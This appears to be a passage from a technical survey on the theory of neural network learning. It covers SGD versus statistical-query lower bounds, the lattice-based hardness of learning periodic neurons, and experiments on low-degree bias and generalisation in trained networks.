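With a million weights, 10,000 steps and s = δ = 0.01, this tolerance is 10⁻¹¹. By the counting argument for hidden polynomials, the run's 10¹⁰ queries could then exclude up to 10³² directions. When n = 10,000, N(n,k) exceeds 10³² only for degree 10 and above, so the argument proves nothing about the run at lower degrees.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds no such noise. Its only randomness after the start of training comes from the choice of examples.

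### Precision against batch size

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when SGD is stronger than a statistical-query algorithm in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. In their setup, inputs are strings of n bits, labels are 0 or 1, and each step uses a fresh batch of b examples. Training clips each example's gradient entries to [−1, 1], averages them over the batch, and rounds the averages to multiples of the precision ρ. Rounding may change an entry by up to 3ρ/4, and the results hold for the least helpful rounding.

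For some fixed constant C, and allowing an extra error of δ, they proved the following:

- For every batch size, SGD can simulate any statistical-query algorithm of tolerance τ, with ρ = τ/16.
- If bρ < 1/8, SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from raw examples. Simulating an algorithm that uses M examples takes on the order of Mn/δ steps.
- If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), then T steps of SGD on p weights achieve nothing that a statistical-query algorithm could not achieve with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8.

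| Precision ρ | SGD can simulate any learner | SGD is no stronger than statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴ | b = 1 | b above 256 × C log(Tp/δ) |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | b up to 127 | b above 1 million × C log(Tp/δ) |
| 2⁻²⁴ | b up to 2 million | b above 2.8 × 10¹⁴ × C log(Tp/δ) |

Nobody has settled what happens for batch sizes between the two ranges.

The two conditions compare the rounding error ρ with the effect of a single example and with the sampling error of the whole batch. Changing one example moves a batch average by about 1/b, so if ρ is well below 1/b, each example detectably changes the gradient. The sampling error is about 1/√b, so if ρ is well above 1/√b, rounding hides the difference between the batch average and the true average, leaving only the information in the true average.

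### How SGD can copy an arbitrary learner

Suppose a gradient entry equals the fraction of the b examples in a batch that have some property. This fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so if the entry is computed with error below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact count. The construction uses such counts to extract complete examples from batches.

It builds up an example bit by bit. At each step it counts how many examples in a fresh batch begin with the bits chosen so far, and how many of those have a 1 in each later position.

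- If no example matches, it tries again with a new batch.
- If exactly one matches, the counts in the later positions are all 0 or 1, and they spell out the rest of that example.
- If several match, it chooses the next bit at random, in proportion to the counts, and continues with a new batch.

The result is distributed exactly like a random labelled example. With uniformly random bits and b = 100, about seven bits are usually enough to narrow the batch to one match.

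The counts must enter the weights through the gradient. Suppose a model outputs 1 − Σ w_jΦ_j(x), where Φ_j(x) is 1 if x has property j and 0 otherwise, and all w_j start at zero. The model initially outputs 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient of the squared loss. After one step of size 1, w_j equals the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and property j. A similar model that starts with output 0 handles the other label.

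Abbe and colleagues chain such models together so that the counts already stored in the weights determine what the next step measures. A polynomial-size network can then carry out the computations of any learner that runs in polynomial time. Such a network can learn hidden parities by Gaussian elimination, which statistical queries cannot do efficiently, so the premise about worst-case error fails in general.

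The network's power comes from many weights receiving gradients from the same batch. Simulating an arbitrary learner is impossible with an oracle that answers only one yes-or-no question per batch, even without rounding error.

An earlier paper had found this contrast for batches of one example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, built a network on which SGD can copy any polynomial-time learner, even with some added noise. They also proved a limit that weakens as the batch shrinks. For parities of k unknown coordinates, the network's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by at most about

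(J/σ) · (1/b + 1/C(n,k))^(1/4),

where σ is the size of the noise added to the gradients and J measures how far training would move the weights on random labels. For large batches and growing k, this is close to zero unless J/σ is huge. With b = 1, the second factor is above 1, and the bound is of little use.

Training that uses the same M examples at every step obeys similar rules. It can simulate any learner that needs M examples if Mρ < 1/8. The proof that it is no stronger than statistical queries requires

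Mρ² > C(Tp log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)).

The algorithm of Vempala and Wilmes reuses its sample in this way and has as many trainable weights as examples (p = M), so its sample can't satisfy this condition at any useful precision.

These simulations need a specially built network with a particular initialization. Abbe and colleagues do not think practical deep learning works like this. The result rules out a general theorem that SGD on every network is limited to statistical queries, but leaves open whether the limit holds for the networks people train in practice.

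### When worst-case error is too pessimistic

Ordinary networks can also beat a statistical-query prediction without reading individual examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a small example in which the inputs are random strings of n values, each ±1, and the label is one unknown coordinate, y = x_i.

If n = 10,000 and we average y·x over 20 examples, coordinate i of the average is exactly 1, because y·x_i = 1 in every example. Any other coordinate of the average equals 1 only if that coordinate of x agrees with the label in all 20 examples, which has probability 2⁻²⁰. The expected number of the other 9,999 coordinates that do this is about 0.01, so 20 examples nearly always identify i.

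Now suppose the learner can only query an oracle that returns vectors. A query assigns each example a vector of length at most 1, and the oracle returns the average vector with an error of length at most τ. For the natural query, y·x/√n, the true average has length 1/√n = 0.01, so an oracle with τ = 0.01 or more can return zero instead.

Barzilai and Shamir proved that any algorithm needs at least τ²n/2 queries to this oracle. If each query takes about 1/τ² fresh examples, the total is about n/2, or 5,000 examples instead of 20.

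With 20 examples, the sampling error has length 0.22, 22 times the length of the signal. But this error is spread over all the coordinates, with only about 0.002 in each, while the signal of 0.01 is concentrated in a single coordinate. A statistical-query oracle can put its whole error in that coordinate.

How wrong the prediction is depends on how the oracle measures error. A learner could instead ask for the average of y·x_j separately for each j, with a tolerance of 0.4. This takes 10,000 queries, but about 200 examples are enough to answer all of them.

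Euclidean error is harder to avoid when the hidden direction can point anywhere. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2020) studies a problem in which each example is an n × n matrix with entries v_iv_j plus standard Gaussian noise, where v is an unknown unit vector. A gradient method looks for a unit vector w that makes w·(Aw) large, where A is the average of the examples.

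A random starting point has an overlap of about 1/√n with v, so the useful part of the first gradient is proportional to 1/√n. With M examples, the noise has length √(n/M), but its component along v is only about 1/√M. The signal exceeds this component once M is well above n. If an adversary could choose the noise's direction, the noise could cancel the signal until M is well above n². For n = 10,000, n² is 100 million.

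Barzilai and Shamir's other example is estimating the average of random n × n matrices of bounded size. On the order of log n samples are enough, while the statistical-query bound gives a power of n.

### Limits for plain SGD without the query model

Barzilai and Shamir then prove lower bounds for SGD with its real sampling noise. They allow any network whose first layer is linear, so the output depends on the input x only through the products w·x with the first-layer weight vectors w. Each step uses one new example. In the theorem, they track the overlap between the first-layer weights and the directions that the target depends on.

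Consider a single neuron. Its gradient on example x_t is a_t x_t, where a_t is a number that depends on the example and the current weights. After T steps with learning rate η, the weight vector is

w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_Tx_T).

If the a_t were fixed numbers of size 1 and the inputs were Gaussian, the sum would be a random walk with no preferred direction. Its length would grow like √(Tn), since each input has length about √n and the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Its component along any fixed direction u would grow only like √T. The overlap with u, which is the ratio of the two, would therefore stay near 1/√n, or 0.01 when n = 10,000.

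In real training, a_t depends on x_t, which changes the picture in two ways.

First, a few examples with very large values of a_t could dominate the sum. Barzilai and Shamir control this with a gradient condition number, roughly the largest possible a_t² divided by the average a_t². If the condition number stays bounded as n grows, the component along u is still about √n times smaller than the length.

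Second, the average gradient may push the weights consistently towards u. If the push has size ψ, it contributes Tψ after T steps, while the random part contributes √T, which is larger as long as T is below 1/ψ². For a hard target, ψ is small when the overlap is small, so the overlap stays small and the push stays weak.

Two applications use standard Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, which is the negative of the product of the network's output and the label. The networks are sums of neurons σ(w·x) with random initial weights, and the conditions on σ allow the ReLU and the sine function.

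The target is the periodic function sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √n, and the learning rate is at most 1/n. When n is large enough, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(n^(1/3)) steps, except with probability at most 2m·exp(−n^(1/3)), where m is the number of neurons. The value of exp(n^(1/3)) is about 2.3 billion for n = 10,000 and about 10⁴³ for n = 1,000,000.

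When n = 10,000, the target completes about 16 periods as u·x changes by one standard deviation. Positive and negative labels therefore cancel almost perfectly in any average that a poorly aligned neuron can compute. The target has information exponent 1, but its linear component, of size √n·e^(−n/2), is far too small to help. SGD fails even if every neuron uses a sine activation.

**Targets with information exponent k.** The target is a bounded function of u·x, and the length of u does not grow with n. The push is then about (1/√n)^(k−1), so 1/ψ² is n^(k−1). Up to logarithms and constants, SGD needs at least

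n^max(k−1, 1)

steps before the loss improves noticeably. For z² exp(−z²), which has k = 4, that is about n³, or a million steps when n = 100.

Earlier work by Ben Arous and colleagues found the same rate, but for weight vectors kept at length 1 and learning rates of at most about n^(−max(k/2, 1)). The new theorem allows learning rates up to about 1/√(nk), ignoring logarithms. For n = 10,000 and k = 3, this raises the limit from about 10⁻⁶ to about 0.006.

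For k ≥ 3, this limit is stricter than the correlational bound of n^(k/2), which must also hold for methods such as smoothing the loss.

Barzilai and Shamir extend the second result to deep networks and to targets with several hidden directions. Learning a product of p bounded functions with average zero, each of a different hidden direction, requires about n^(p−1) steps when p is at least 2. The extension assumes that n is much larger than the square of the first layer's width and that the gradient condition number stays bounded. They prove the bound on the condition number for sums of neurons, but only argue that it is plausible for deep networks.

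The network that learns parities by copying Gaussian elimination violates the assumption. The gradients of some of its neurons vanish during training, which makes the condition number infinite. It is an open question whether only such artificial networks violate the assumption.

The restriction to the correlation loss also matters, because with the squared loss the average gradient contains a term that depends on the network's output and can be large even if the weights have no overlap with u. The theorem's condition that a small overlap implies a small average gradient then fails as stated. With the squared loss, reusing a batch can also transform the label, but the theorem excludes reuse by taking a new example at every step. For larger batches, Barzilai and Shamir expect the same sample bounds to hold but have not proved it.

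### Learning a wave by lattice reduction

High-frequency waves are hard for SGD, but a very different algorithm can learn them if the labels are exact. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the target cos(2πγ w·x), with Gaussian inputs x, an unknown unit vector w and a known frequency γ. Its algorithm recovers w up to sign from n + 1 examples in polynomial time.

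Applying the inverse cosine to label i gives a number z_i between 0 and 1/2 such that

γ w·x_i = ±z_i + K_i,

where the sign and the integer K_i are unknown. If the learner knew them, finding w would only require solving linear equations.

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions satisfy some relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{n+1}x_{n+1} = 0, which the learner can compute from the inputs. Multiplying the equation for example i by λ_i and adding them all up makes the left side zero. What remains is

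Σ ±λ_iz_i + Σ K_iλ_i = 0,

a relation with unknown integer coefficients between 2n + 2 known numbers. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points), finds the integers.

The algorithm needs very accurate labels to tell the true relation apart from false ones. Exponentially many integer combinations have coefficients of moderate size, and many of them come very close to zero by chance. The guarantee allows a label error of at most exp(−(n log n)³), so for n = 100 the labels must be correct to about 42 million decimal places.

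With larger errors, the problem appears to be hard for every efficient algorithm, not only those based on averages. Suppose the frequency is at least 2√n and the label errors are as large as some fixed negative power of n. Song and colleagues proved that even a polynomial-time learner that does only slightly better than a constant prediction would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists.

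The proof starts from the fractional parts of numbers of the form γ w·x + noise. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these from random numbers. Shifting the cosine's input by a whole period does not change its value, so applying it to the fractional parts gives the target's labels with a little noise. A successful learner would predict these labels better than a constant does, but it could not do so for labels made from random numbers, so it would distinguish the two cases. Random label noise of a suitable form is enough for this argument. The data still contain enough information to find w, since an exponential-time search can do so from about n log n examples, even if each label has a small constant error.

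In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which this hardness result relies on.

The sine in Barzilai and Shamir's theorem has a frequency of about 0.16√n, so the lattice argument does not cover it. Their theorem applies to SGD with exact labels, while Song and colleagues' lower bound applies to all efficient algorithms with noisy labels.

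### Which limits still need the query model

Several parts of the match between gradient descent and its lower bounds can be proved without statistical queries. The table lists the main limits, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Limit | Where it applies | Depends on the query model? |
|---|---|---|
| n^k neurons and samples | frozen hidden layer, however training sets the output weights | no |
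| N(n,k) samples | every algorithm, if the target can be any polynomial of degree k | no |
| n^max(k−1, 1) steps | SGD on single examples with the correlation loss; bounded targets with information exponent k | no |
| n^(k/2) samples | all methods that use only correlations with the label, such as smoothed SGD | yes |
| n^k queries | sparse parities | yes |
| n^Ω(k) accuracy or very many queries | the hidden-direction polynomials of Vempala and Wilmes | yes |

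Vempala and Wilmes's statistical-query bound is therefore unnecessary for the fixed-feature training they analysed, since the first limit already applies to it. The bound matters for networks whose hidden layer is trained, where it is meant to rule out a better gradient method. It remains a heuristic there unless training adds noise to the gradients or rounds them coarsely enough for the theorems above to apply.

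## Low-degree bias in trained networks: the experiments

Most of the theorems so far assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. Photographs do not vary this way, and people usually train networks with several hidden layers. Experiments closer to ordinary practice bear on three claims: that networks learn low-degree functions first, that high-degree functions are far harder to learn, and that this bias is why trained networks do well on new data. The evidence for the learning order is good once the order accounts for the inputs' unequal variances, but the evidence that the bias explains generalisation is mixed.

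### Results from 2018 to 2023

The early experiments did not measure degree. In 2018, Rahaman and colleagues published sine-wave experiments that ordered functions by frequency. Nakkiran, Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks early in training mostly agree with a linear classifier. In 2023, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found that networks at first use only the mean and covariance of their data. A mean is an average of degree-1 functions of the input and a covariance is an average of degree-2 functions, so this result is close to an ordering by degree.

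### Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others

On the sphere, all harmonics of one degree take equally long to learn because no direction is special. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so overall brightness varies much more than fine texture. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and gives the variance γ_i along each. The effective dimension, (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², equals n when all n variances are equal. It is about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million synthetic pictures that imitate CIFAR-10, although each picture has 3,072 pixel values.

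That figure comes from Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, who worked out how unequal variances change the order of learning. They start from a kernel that depends only on the dot product of two inputs and write it as a power series,

K(x, x′) = Σ c_k (x·x′)^k / k!.

With a single input direction of variance γ, using this kernel amounts to linear regression on the features 1, √c₁·x, √(c₂/2)·x² and so on. If the coefficients c_k fall quickly, each feature has a much smaller average square than the one before it, so the constant comes first and x second. Removing the overlap between x² and the constant leaves a multiple of x² − γ, the degree-2 Hermite polynomial for this variance. The average square of x² − γ is 2γ², so the kernel's multiplier for it is (c₂/2)·2γ² = c₂γ².

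With several directions, the variances multiply. A Hermite polynomial with degree k₁ in the first direction, k₂ in the second and so on, and total degree k, has the multiplier

λ = c_k · γ₁^k₁ · γ₂^k₂ ⋯

This λ plays the same role as α_k² on the sphere, since gradient descent with a fixed kernel learns the polynomial in time proportional to 1/λ. If all n variances equal 1/n, then λ = c_k/n^k, which depends only on the degree, so gradient descent learns the polynomials in the same order as on the sphere.

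Suppose two directions, x₁ and x₂, have variances 1 and 0.01, and c_k drops tenfold with each degree. As targets, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 10x₂ both have variance 1.

| Target | Degree | λ/c₀ | Learning time with a fixed kernel, relative to z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| z₂² − 1 | 2 | 0.000001 | 100,000 |

The quadratic in the high-variance direction is learned ten times sooner than the linear function of the low-variance direction, and the cubic z₁³ − 3z₁ is learned at the same time as z₂. A quadratic in direction i is learned before a linear function of direction j whenever c₂γ_i² > c₁γ_j. A weaker form of low-degree bias remains, because multiplying a degree-k polynomial by one more coordinate z_i lowers λ as long as c_(k+1)γ_i < c_k.

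Karkada and colleagues proved the rule for Gaussian inputs in limits where the coefficients c_k fall very fast. For real data it is an approximation that can fail. The predictions broke down when they made a Gaussian kernel so narrow that the coefficients no longer fell quickly. For kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel, accurate predictions also required an effective dimension of about 20 or more. Agreement was good on CIFAR-10 and progressively worse on pictures of house numbers, handwritten digits, and a table of mushroom features. The data's distribution along the leading directions looks less Gaussian in the same order.

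### The order of learning

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the rule also holds for networks that train all their weights, using networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 ReLU neurons each. They trained each network to fit a single Hermite polynomial on fresh batches of 1,024 inputs. They recorded the number of steps needed for the mean squared error to fall to 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate. The inputs were either CIFAR-5m images or 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors with variance (i + 6)^(−1.7) in direction i.

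The unequal variances in this Gaussian data change the ranking of the targets. With the paper's coefficients for the tangent kernel of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the quadratic in the leading direction ranks ahead of the linear function for about 150 of the 200 directions.

For both kinds of input, λ predicted the learning time well, but the time grew like 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. The exponent stayed the same when the experimenters changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or variances. When they rescaled the network so that its hidden weights hardly moved, the time grew like 1/λ, as for a fixed kernel. Training the hidden layers therefore left the order of learning unchanged but made the learning times less far apart. In the two-direction example, the ratio between the learning times for z₁ and z₂² − 1 would fall from 100,000 to about 316.

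Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, offer an explanation of the square root. They replace the network with polynomial regression on inputs that pass through a trainable linear map. For a target with a single Hermite term, training then follows gradient descent on

½ (1 − √λ · b · a₁^k₁ · a₂^k₂ ⋯)²,

where b stands for the output weights and a_i for the hidden layer's scaling of direction i. If the a_i stay at 1, b has to reach 1/√λ and starts moving at speed √λ, which takes a time of order 1/λ. If the a_i can also grow, each increase in b speeds up the a_i and the reverse, and the time drops to order 1/√λ, with an extra logarithm for linear targets.

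The replacement has no rigorous derivation, so its support comes from experiments. Turnbull and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8,192 neurons on Gaussian inputs with 100 directions of unequal variance. The measured times closely matched the equations for linear targets, and slightly less closely for quadratics in high-variance directions. The equations also predict that learning z_i² − 1 takes fewer steps than learning a product z_iz_j with the same λ, by a factor of √2, and the experiments confirmed this.

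Training on each polynomial separately gives the time a network takes to learn it on its own. These times may not predict the order in which a network learns the terms of a mixture, since learning one term can speed up another, as it does for staircase targets. Turnbull and colleagues therefore also trained on z₁ + z₁z₂ and on z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. The loss fell in two steps for the shorter target and three for the longer one, at roughly the predicted times. They saw these steps only when the variances were very unequal, with a ratio of about 1,000 in the two-term run. That run cannot separate the effect of degree from that of variance, because z₁z₂ has both the higher degree and the low-variance factor.

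Evidence about order is harder to get for real labels, because nobody knows their polynomial components beforehand. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* uses a procedure based only on low-degree correlations. At each layer, it averages the label times each feature, and the label times each product of two features, over the training set. It keeps the combinations of features with the strongest correlations, passes them through random neurons, and repeats these steps at the next layer. A linear fit on the last layer gives the prediction.

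The comparison used a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with both fully connected and convolutional networks. With little data, the procedure matched or beat gradient descent on test error, but with more data it did so only against networks at an early stage of training. In a network with four hidden layers, gradient descent moved the eight strongest directions of each layer towards the directions that the procedure selects. When gradient descent trained one layer at a time, the overlap between the two sets of directions rose in the layer being trained and then stayed roughly constant. When it trained all layers together, the overlap did not follow such clean stages.

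This supports the idea that gradient descent first learns features that can be detected from low-degree correlations. It is weaker evidence about degree in the original pixels, because a quadratic function of third-layer features can have a very high degree in the pixels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure the degree of a network's function more directly. They take two inputs, evaluate the network at many points on the line between them, and fit a polynomial in the position along that line. They then multiply the degree of each term by the absolute value of its coefficient and add the results. The effective degree is the average of this sum over many pairs of inputs. A normalised version divides by the sum of the absolute coefficients. Restricting a polynomial to a random line almost never lowers its degree,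 so x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ still has degree 10 along almost every line.

In one experiment, a two-layer Transformer learned division modulo 97 from 30 percent of the possible cases. Networks trained on this task show "grokking", which means they memorise the training cases first and only much later answer new ones correctly. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the validation loss dropped, and then fell.

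The rise fits a progression from simple to complicated functions, but the theory of a frozen hidden layer with unlimited data does not predict the fall, because in that setting every component of the learned function only grows towards its final size. The order from low to high degree may therefore describe early training better than the whole of training.

### The cost of high degrees

For kernel regression, the multipliers λ also determine how much data is needed to learn each polynomial. With M samples and almost no penalty on large coefficients, the method learns roughly the M polynomials with the largest λ. Karkada and colleagues compared this prediction with measurements on CIFAR-5m, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. For single Hermite polynomials, they predicted the number of samples needed to reduce the error to 0.5, including the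 constant factor. A model with equal variances fit the measured learning curves poorly.

Learning time still grows exponentially with the degree, at a rate that depends on the direction. In the Gaussian data with 200 directions, the leading direction has a variance of about 0.037, so each extra factor of z₁ divides λ by about 27, leaving aside the coefficients c_k. If the same total variance were spread equally over all 200 directions, each extra factor would divide λ by about 570. For networks that train their hidden layers, learning time is multiplied by the square roots of these numbers, about 5 and 24. The n^k law is thus a worst case for data of this kind, and applies to polynomials that involve many low-variance directions.

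Composition can further reduce the number of samples needed. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* includes a synthetic target that computes √n hidden quadratic functions of n Gaussian inputs, then applies a quadratic function to those and passes the result through tanh. A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of n⁴ samples before it can beat a constant prediction. With n between 80 and 140, the error of the layer-by-layer procedure dropped at around n^2.5 samples. For n = 100 and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 samples instead of 100 million. The result leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent does as well on this target.

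On the animals-and-vehicles task, the same paper predicts how much data each feature needs. A feature should emerge when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√M for M training pictures and grows with the number of competing features. To test this, the experiment compared the features found with M pictures to those found with 60,000, over 100 random subsets for each M. The overlaps rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. Features that correlate weakly with the label therefore need more data on real pictures, although the experiment sorts features by correlation and not by degree.

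Few experiments measure learning at high degree directly, partly because training takes so long. Turnbull and colleagues, for example, left out single-term targets of degree 3 and above because of the predicted training times.

### Does the bias explain generalisation?

The theory of kernel regression makes the link between bias and generalisation exact enough to test. Write v_i for the coefficient of the target on the i-th Hermite polynomial and λ_i for its multiplier. Without label noise, the test error is approximately a common factor times

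Σ v_i² · (κ/(λ_i + κ))²,

where the threshold κ falls as the number of samples grows. Polynomials with λ_i far above κ contribute almost nothing, and those with λ_i far below κ contribute their full size. The bias therefore helps when the target consists mostly of polynomials with large λ, and the same bias hurts when it does not.

Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict test errors for real labels, such as vehicles against animals, and the predictions matched the measured curves well. They first had to estimate the coefficients v_i from 80,000 labelled pictures. The formula thus explains why a kernel method does well once the labels are known to suit it, but not why the labels people give to photographs do suit it.

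For trained networks, the best support comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Across these networks, a higher effective degree correlated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a rival measure based on how fast the loss rises when the weights move, correlated less strongly with the gap. In networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree still correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively.

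A correlation does not show that a low degree causes the smaller gap, so the experiments also included training with a penalty on the effective degree added to the loss. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very small vision Transformer | 87.80 | 90.82 |
| ImageNet, small vision Transformer | 71.37 | 72.76 |
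| ImageNet, same network, stronger training recipe | 74.42 | 75.01 |
| Textual entailment, BERT | 70.28 | 71.12 |
| Digits joined to photographs, digits randomised at test time | 48.05 | 47.95 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is large for a change of this kind. Part of it comes from an extra step that fixes the network's outputs at both ends of each line to the correct labels. Without that step, the accuracy was 90.00. The gain disappeared when the lines ran between random noise images instead of real ones, which suggests that the function's degree near the data is what matters. The gain on textual entailment is smaller than the variation between runs.

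These gains support the view that low-degree functions generalise better on such tasks. They also suggest that the bias of ordinary gradient descent is too weak to find the best low-degree function, since adding an explicit penalty improves generalisation.

The last row of the table is the strongest counter-evidence. Zhang and colleagues, following an earlier design by Shah and colleagues, joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to determine the class. A standard network reached 99.85 percent accuracy on test pictures of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 48.05 percent, about chance, when they randomised the digits, and stayed at 99.85 percent when they randomised the photographs.

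The network had relied on the simpler half and learned almost nothing usable from the other. The degree penalty, which strengthens the preference for simple functions, did not change this. The example is artificial, and the network does generalise to new pictures from the same source. It fails when the simple cue stops being reliable, which is common when people deploy a classifier outside the conditions of its training data.

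Results on larger networks also suggest that no single strength of the bias is best. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They replaced the ReLU with smoother activations in the ResNet versions and rescaled the normalisation layers in the Transformer versions. They measured the bias as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse image detail to its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoother activations raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one ResNet version. The ratio concerns spatial frequency, not polynomial degree, so the comparison with the theory is loose.

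After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on data from new sources and on adversarial images made to fool a different model, but models with a weaker bias were more robust to adversarial images made to fool them directly.

Networks with frozen random layers also have low-degree bias, and their learning times for different polynomials are further apart than those of fully trained networks. If this bias were the main reason for generalisation, networks with frozen layers should do at least as well on new data as networks that learn their features. But on the animals-and-vehicles task, random features had consistently higher test error than the layer-by-layer procedure, which uses the labels to choose its features. Adapting the features to the task therefore contributes something that low-degree bias alone does not.
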